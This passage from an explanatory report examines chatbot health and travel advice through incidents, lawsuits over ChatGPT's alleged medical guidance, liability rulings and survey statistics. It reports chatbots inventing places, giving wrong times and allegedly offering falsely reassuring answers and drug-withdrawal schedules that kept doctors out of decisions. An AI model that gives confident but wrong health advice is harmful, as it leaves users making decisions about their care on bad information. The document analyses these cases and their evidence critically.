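The same BBC report describes a couple who climbed Mount Misen in Japan to see the sunset. ChatGPT had given them 5:30 p.m. as the time of the last cable car down, but the service had already closed, and they were stranded at the top. In January 2026, CNN and others reported that tourists were arriving in Weldborough, a small place in Tasmania, to look for hot springs that don't exist. An AI-generated article on a tour company's website had recommended them.

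Some of these stories rest on one person's account, and none involved a serious injury, but there is little doubt that the chatbots were the cause. Nobody travels to an invented canyon unless something has described it to them, whereas a man who wants to give up chloride may find bromide without a chatbot.

### When the answer helped

Chatbots have also helped people get care they needed. In 2023, an American mother told the television programme Today that her young son had seen 17 doctors in three years about chronic pain. She typed the notes from his MRI scan into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, a condition in which tissue holds the spinal cord in place and stretches it. A neurosurgeon confirmed the diagnosis from the scan and operated.

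Lauren Bannon, who went public with her story in 2025, had been told that she had rheumatoid arthritis. ChatGPT suggested Hashimoto's disease, a thyroid disorder, and she asked her doctor for a test. The scan that followed found cancer in her thyroid. She says ChatGPT saved her life, although it had not suggested cancer.

These accounts need the same scrutiny as the accounts of harm. Without the chatbot, the boy might still have reached the right surgeon a few months later, and another doctor might have examined Bannon's thyroid. Both stories come mainly from grateful users. But in each, a doctor tested the chatbot's suggestion before anyone acted on it. Winters and Wan allegedly received answers that kept doctors out of the decision, so nobody could catch a mistake.

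Neither kind of story shows how often people are harmed. The Next Web reports OpenAI's claim that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. If the number is 200 million, and one in a million is seriously harmed by following the answer, that would be 200 people a week, or roughly 10,000 a year, most of whom would never sue or speak to a journalist. The few known cases are consistent with that rate, but also with one a hundred times lower. If two in a million found care they would otherwise have missed, the people helped could outnumber the people harmed at either rate.

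With so many people using chatbots, some will also fall ill or die by chance soon after a chatbot reassures them. Reporters and lawyers hear about these deaths, but not about the many people whom a chatbot reassured correctly. Testing the answers can't show how often chatbots harm people, because a poor answer harms only those who follow it. For example, The Next Web mentions a study from February 2026 which found that OpenAI's health tool often gave poor advice, especially in emergencies, but that doesn't show how many people followed the advice. The Oxford trial had the right design, comparing people who had chatbots with people who didn't, but it used hypothetical patients.

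### Where responsibility has fallen

The clearest ruling so far concerns Air Canada, which put a chatbot on its own website. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its site. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault. Air Canada knew its own refund policy, could have checked the chatbot's answers against it, and received Moffatt's money.

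OpenAI's position is different because it offers a general tool and its terms forbid relying on that tool for treatment. No court has yet decided whether a developer is liable for a chatbot's health advice. One San Francisco judge is handling many of the California lawsuits over harm from ChatGPT, including the Wans', in a joint proceeding. Tech Justice Law says other families' cases had joined that proceeding by February 2026.

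One of the claimants' two main arguments is that ChatGPT acts as an unlicensed doctor. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the Wans consider designing a schedule for coming off a drug to be practising medicine, and Winters makes a similar claim. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is not a doctor, but this does not fully answer the claimants, who allege that it practises without a licence.

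The other argument treats ChatGPT as a defective product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let such a claim proceed against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, but only where it concerned the app's design, not the ideas its chatbots expressed. The companies in that case later agreed to settle. The distinction could matter a great deal for health advice, because a wrong diagnosis looks like expression while a missing safeguard looks like design. This may be why so much of the Winters complaint is about updates to ChatGPT's memory and tone. The Wans make a similar point about OpenAI's rules for its models. Colliander reports that the Wans describe these rules as absolute on copyrighted text but adjustable by the user on medical advice.

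Section 230, the liability shield for websites, may not protect OpenAI. The law professor Ryan Calo told the Daily Journal that it does not apply because OpenAI itself publishes ChatGPT's output.

Users have borne most of the losses. The man with bromide poisoning spent three weeks in hospital, and the tourists in Peru paid for a trip to a place that did not exist. Even users who win a lawsuit may be held partly to blame, because California juries can divide fault between the two sides. If a jury decided that Winters should have listened to the people urging him to see a doctor, it could reduce his damages without rejecting his claim.

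## What surveys say about use, trust and reported harm

Polls give a fairly good estimate of how many people ask a chatbot about their health, but a poor estimate of how many of them its advice has hurt.

### How many people ask about their health

Pew Research Center figures cited in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) show that 49% of US adults have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. KFF (2026), a health policy nonprofit, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, including 29% for physical health and 16% for mental health. West Health and Gallup surveyed more than 5,500 adults and put the share at one in four.

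KFF got a very different result in May 2026, when only 41% of adults said they never use AI for health information. That leaves almost 60% who do, nearly twice the earlier figure. Use can't have grown that much in three months, but the question had changed. KFF first asked about use in the past year, then asked how often people use "AI tools or chatbots". In the second poll, 31% chose "occasionally", which has no time limit and could include someone who had done it only once.

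The May figure is also higher than Pew's 49% for people who have ever used a chatbot for anything. Some of KFF's respondents were probably thinking of the AI summaries that appear above ordinary search results.

Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,111 US adults in October 2025 how often they get health information from chatbots. In Canada, CP24's *Are Canadians turning to AI for medical advice?* (2026) reports a national poll by Liaison Strategies, and Université Laval (2026) gives figures for internet users in Quebec.

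| Poll | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, October 2025 | Getting health information from chatbots at least "sometimes" | 22% |
| Pew Research Center, October 2025 | The same, including "rarely" | 40% |
| KFF, February to March 2026 | Seeking health information or advice from AI in the past year | 32% |
| KFF, May 2026 | Using AI for health information at least monthly | 29% |
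| KFF, May 2026 | The same, at least "occasionally" | About 60% |
| Canada, reported by CP24 | Using AI for health advice in the past 12 months | 46% |
| Quebec internet users, Université Laval | Ever asking AI for health advice | 27% |

The Quebec figure covers any time in the past but is still far below the Canadian figure for a single year. Wording alone can't explain that gap, so timing, region or sampling must matter too.

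KFF asked adults the same question twice and found that the share using AI for health information at least monthly rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* found the biggest increases among first-time users and people aged 45 and older.

### Who goes on to see a doctor

In KFF's first 2026 poll, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had asked about their mental health. Roughly 12% of all adults had asked AI about their physical health and not followed up, and roughly 9% had done the same for their mental health. Among adults under 30, these figures were 21% and 16%.

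Not all of these people missed care they needed. Someone who asks how long a cold lasts has no reason to see a doctor, and KFF didn't ask how serious the problem was. The more worrying group is the 16% of adults who used AI to help decide whether to seek medical care, because a falsely reassuring answer could keep them at home, as Scott Winters alleges happened to him.

Among people who had used AI for health, 65% said wanting quick information was a major reason. Fewer cited the cost of seeing a provider (19%), or having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment (18%). Users under 30 were more likely to cite this lack of access than those aged 50 and older (38% compared with 6%). People without insurance were no more likely than others to ask AI about physical health, but they were about twice as likely to ask about mental health (30% compared with 14%).

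Care is mostly free at the point of use in Britain, but delays still lead some people to use chatbots. In a King's College London survey of 2,093 UK adults in March 2026, about one in seven had turned to AI instead of their GP (King's Health Partners, 2026). A quarter of those who used chatbots for health advice said they were waiting too long for NHS services, and 39% weren't sure their problem was serious enough for a GP.

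### Using a chatbot without trusting it

In a November 2025 survey for the Canadian Medical Association, 27% of people trusted AI to provide accurate health information, but about half used it for that purpose. Some of the gap could arise because the 27% figure includes non-users, who tend to trust AI less. KFF found that 69% of Americans who had asked AI about their physical health trusted it to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't.

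That can't be the whole explanation in Canada. Even if everyone who trusted AI also used it, about 23% of the population, or nearly half of all users, would use it without trusting it.

One reason is probably convenience. Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* reports that 48% of chatbot users called the health information they get from chatbots extremely or very convenient, while 17% called it extremely or very accurate. Another 58% called it "somewhat accurate", which may be good enough for someone who only wants to know what to ask a doctor. For health care providers, the figures were 49% for convenience and 66% for accuracy.

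The gap is also wider because the Canadian figure for use includes AI results in Google searches, which people can read without choosing to consult AI. People may also judge "AI" in general more harshly than a particular answer they are reading. In an April 2025 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of more than 1,600 US adults, most of those who saw AI summaries in search results considered them reliable.

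Users' satisfaction is weak evidence that the answers are right. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly everyone who uses chatbots for health finds the information at least somewhat helpful. In the British survey, 59% of people who had used AI for health advice said it had been good for their physical health. Some of them may well have benefited, but people who believe a wrong answer will also call it helpful.

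Confidence is also weak evidence that people can spot false information. KFF found that 69% of people who use AI for health at least monthly believe they can tell whether its health information is true, compared with 51% of those who use it less often or never. Experience might improve people's judgement, or already confident people might use AI more. In experiments, readers who saw only the chatbot's answer rated subtle fabrications almost as accurate as true answers.

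KFF also suggests that this confidence may explain why few people verify what they read on social media or get from AI. However, KFF asked only social media users its detailed questions about verifying health information. Of those users, 36% follow up with a health professional every time or most of the time, but that figure doesn't describe chatbot users.

### "Five times more likely"

In the same Canadian survey, people who acted on AI's health advice were "five times more likely to experience harms" than everyone else, according to the CMA's announcement, reprinted in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Using AI for self-care often leads to harm* (2026). Abacus Data, a polling company, questioned about 5,000 people online for the CMA from 3 to 13 November 2025.

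The Canadian Press report *Doctors warn against dangers of health misinformation from AI sources* (rdnewsNOW, 2026) is more careful, stating that these people were five times more likely to say they had "experienced an adverse reaction or negative effect on their health as a result". The survey therefore measured what people believed had happened to them, and nobody checked their medical records.

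The announcement doesn't give the percentages behind the ratio. They could be 50% and 10%, or 5% and 1%, so the ratio doesn't justify a headline saying that AI "often" leads to harm. The previous year's survey gives some idea of the scale: 23% of its 3,727 respondents had had an adverse reaction or negative health impact from following health advice found online, The Laker reports, but that figure covers all online advice.

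If Abacus used a similar question in 2025, the question could have produced much of the ratio. People who follow no online advice can't be harmed by following it, and they are all counted in the group that didn't follow AI advice. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 400 follow advice from AI, 120 follow only other online advice and 480 follow none. If 30% of each of the first two groups report harm, the rate is 30% among people who follow AI advice (120 of 400) and 6% among everyone else (36 of 600). The ratio is five, even though AI advice in this example is no more harmful than other online advice.

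Illness could also inflate the ratio, because people who are already ill have more reason to seek advice and more setbacks to blame on it. In the following invented example, half of the ill people and 2% of the healthy people report harm, whether or not they followed AI advice.

| Group | People | Report harm |
|---|---|---|
| Followed AI, ill | 1,000 | 500 |
| Followed AI, healthy | 1,000 | 20 |
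| **All who followed AI** | **2,000** | **520 (26%)** |
| Did not follow AI, ill | 200 | 100 |
| Did not follow AI, healthy | 2,800 | 56 |
| **All who did not follow AI** | **3,000** | **156 (5.2%)** |

The ratio is again five, even though AI has made no difference to anyone. Lack of a doctor could have the same effect, because people without one may have more untreated problems and more reason to ask a chatbot. The Canadian Medical Association's *New survey reveals access to primary care growing* (2025) reports that 5.9 million adults in Canada have no regular doctor. In the CMA's 2024 survey, 37% of people said poor access to health care and information had led them to try medical advice they found online.

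The example depends on a very large difference between the groups, though, with half of the people who followed AI advice being ill, compared with 7% of the others. A hidden cause can produce a ratio of five by itself only if it is at least five times as common in one group as in the other, and a gap that wide seems unlikely for illness. Illness, access and the wording of the question could together account for the result, but AI advice may also have caused some of the harm. A much better test would compare people with similar health and access to care who had all followed some online advice.

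The sample adds some uncertainty, though this is a smaller problem than the missing percentages. The CMA's announcement gives a margin of error of 1.38 percentage points for a random sample of the same size, but the Canadian Press points out that an online survey like this one isn't truly random.

The finding changed as people repeated it. In April 2026, CP24's *False online health information prompts doctors to intervene, survey finds* quoted the CMA's president, Margot Burnell, as saying that people who follow online advice have "a five-times increased risk of reporting self-harm". Self-harm normally means injuring oneself on purpose, whereas the survey measured adverse effects on health, such as a bad reaction to a treatment. The quotation also refers to online advice in general rather than AI.

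### What 645 doctors reported

In the April survey that prompted that article, 97% of 645 practising Canadian physicians said they had intervened to prevent or deal with harm after a patient followed false or misleading health information from the internet. According to ILR Today's *Doctors report false health information, lack of health data sharing* (2026), 34% said this happens often, 45% sometimes and 18% rarely.

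The question covered all online information, "including" AI, so the 97% isn't a figure for chatbots alone. One of Burnell's examples was a patient whose rash got worse after they used a steroid cream recommended online, and that advice could have come from any website. In a survey of American doctors that did separate the sources, about a third named AI chatbots as a common source of patients' misinformation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Docs are seeing more patients influenced by mis- and disinformation*.

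Many doctors could also report this kind of intervention even if few patients need it. Suppose a doctor has 4,000 appointments a year, and one in 1,000 requires it. The doctor has a 98% chance of seeing at least one such case that year. The 34% who answered "often" are better evidence of a common problem, although "often" could mean once a week to one doctor and once a month to another.

### Vaccine myths

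People who use AI for health information at least weekly are more likely to believe some false claims about vaccines. In its May 2026 poll of 2,480 US adults, KFF asked about the myth that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine has been proven to cause autism.

| Source of health information | Weekly users who call the myth probably or definitely true | People who never use the source for health |
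|---|---|---|
| AI tools or chatbots | 35% | 20% |
| Social media | 37% | 16% |

The differences remained after KFF accounted for factors such as age, race and ethnicity, education and political party. Weekly AI users were also more likely to believe myths about mRNA vaccines, the type used in some COVID-19 shots.

KFF surveyed people only once, so it can't tell whether they believed the myths before they started using AI. A chatbot might have misled them, or people who distrust official advice might be more likely to turn to one instead. Two-thirds of adults have heard the autism claim, which goes back to a retracted study from the 1990s, so people can come across it without using a chatbot.

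Lacking a trusted health care provider may be part of the explanation. Among adults without one, 46% thought it probably or definitely true that COVID-19 vaccines had killed more people than the virus, compared with 24% of those with one. The factors KFF names in its analysis of AI use don't include having a trusted provider or using social media, so either could account for some of the apparent effect of AI. A poll that followed the same people over time and recorded what their chatbots told them about vaccines would be more informative.

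### Errors people notice in the news

Pollsters have asked less about people being misled by chatbots on other subjects. In *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, Haner (2026) reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they see inaccurate information there at least sometimes.

The true share of users who encounter errors could be higher or lower than this percentage. People can report only the errors they notice, so someone who believes an invented event won't count it. Others may call a true story inaccurate because they dislike it. The figure also covers any inaccuracy, including one the chatbot copied from a news site, and doesn't measure how many people acted on what they read.
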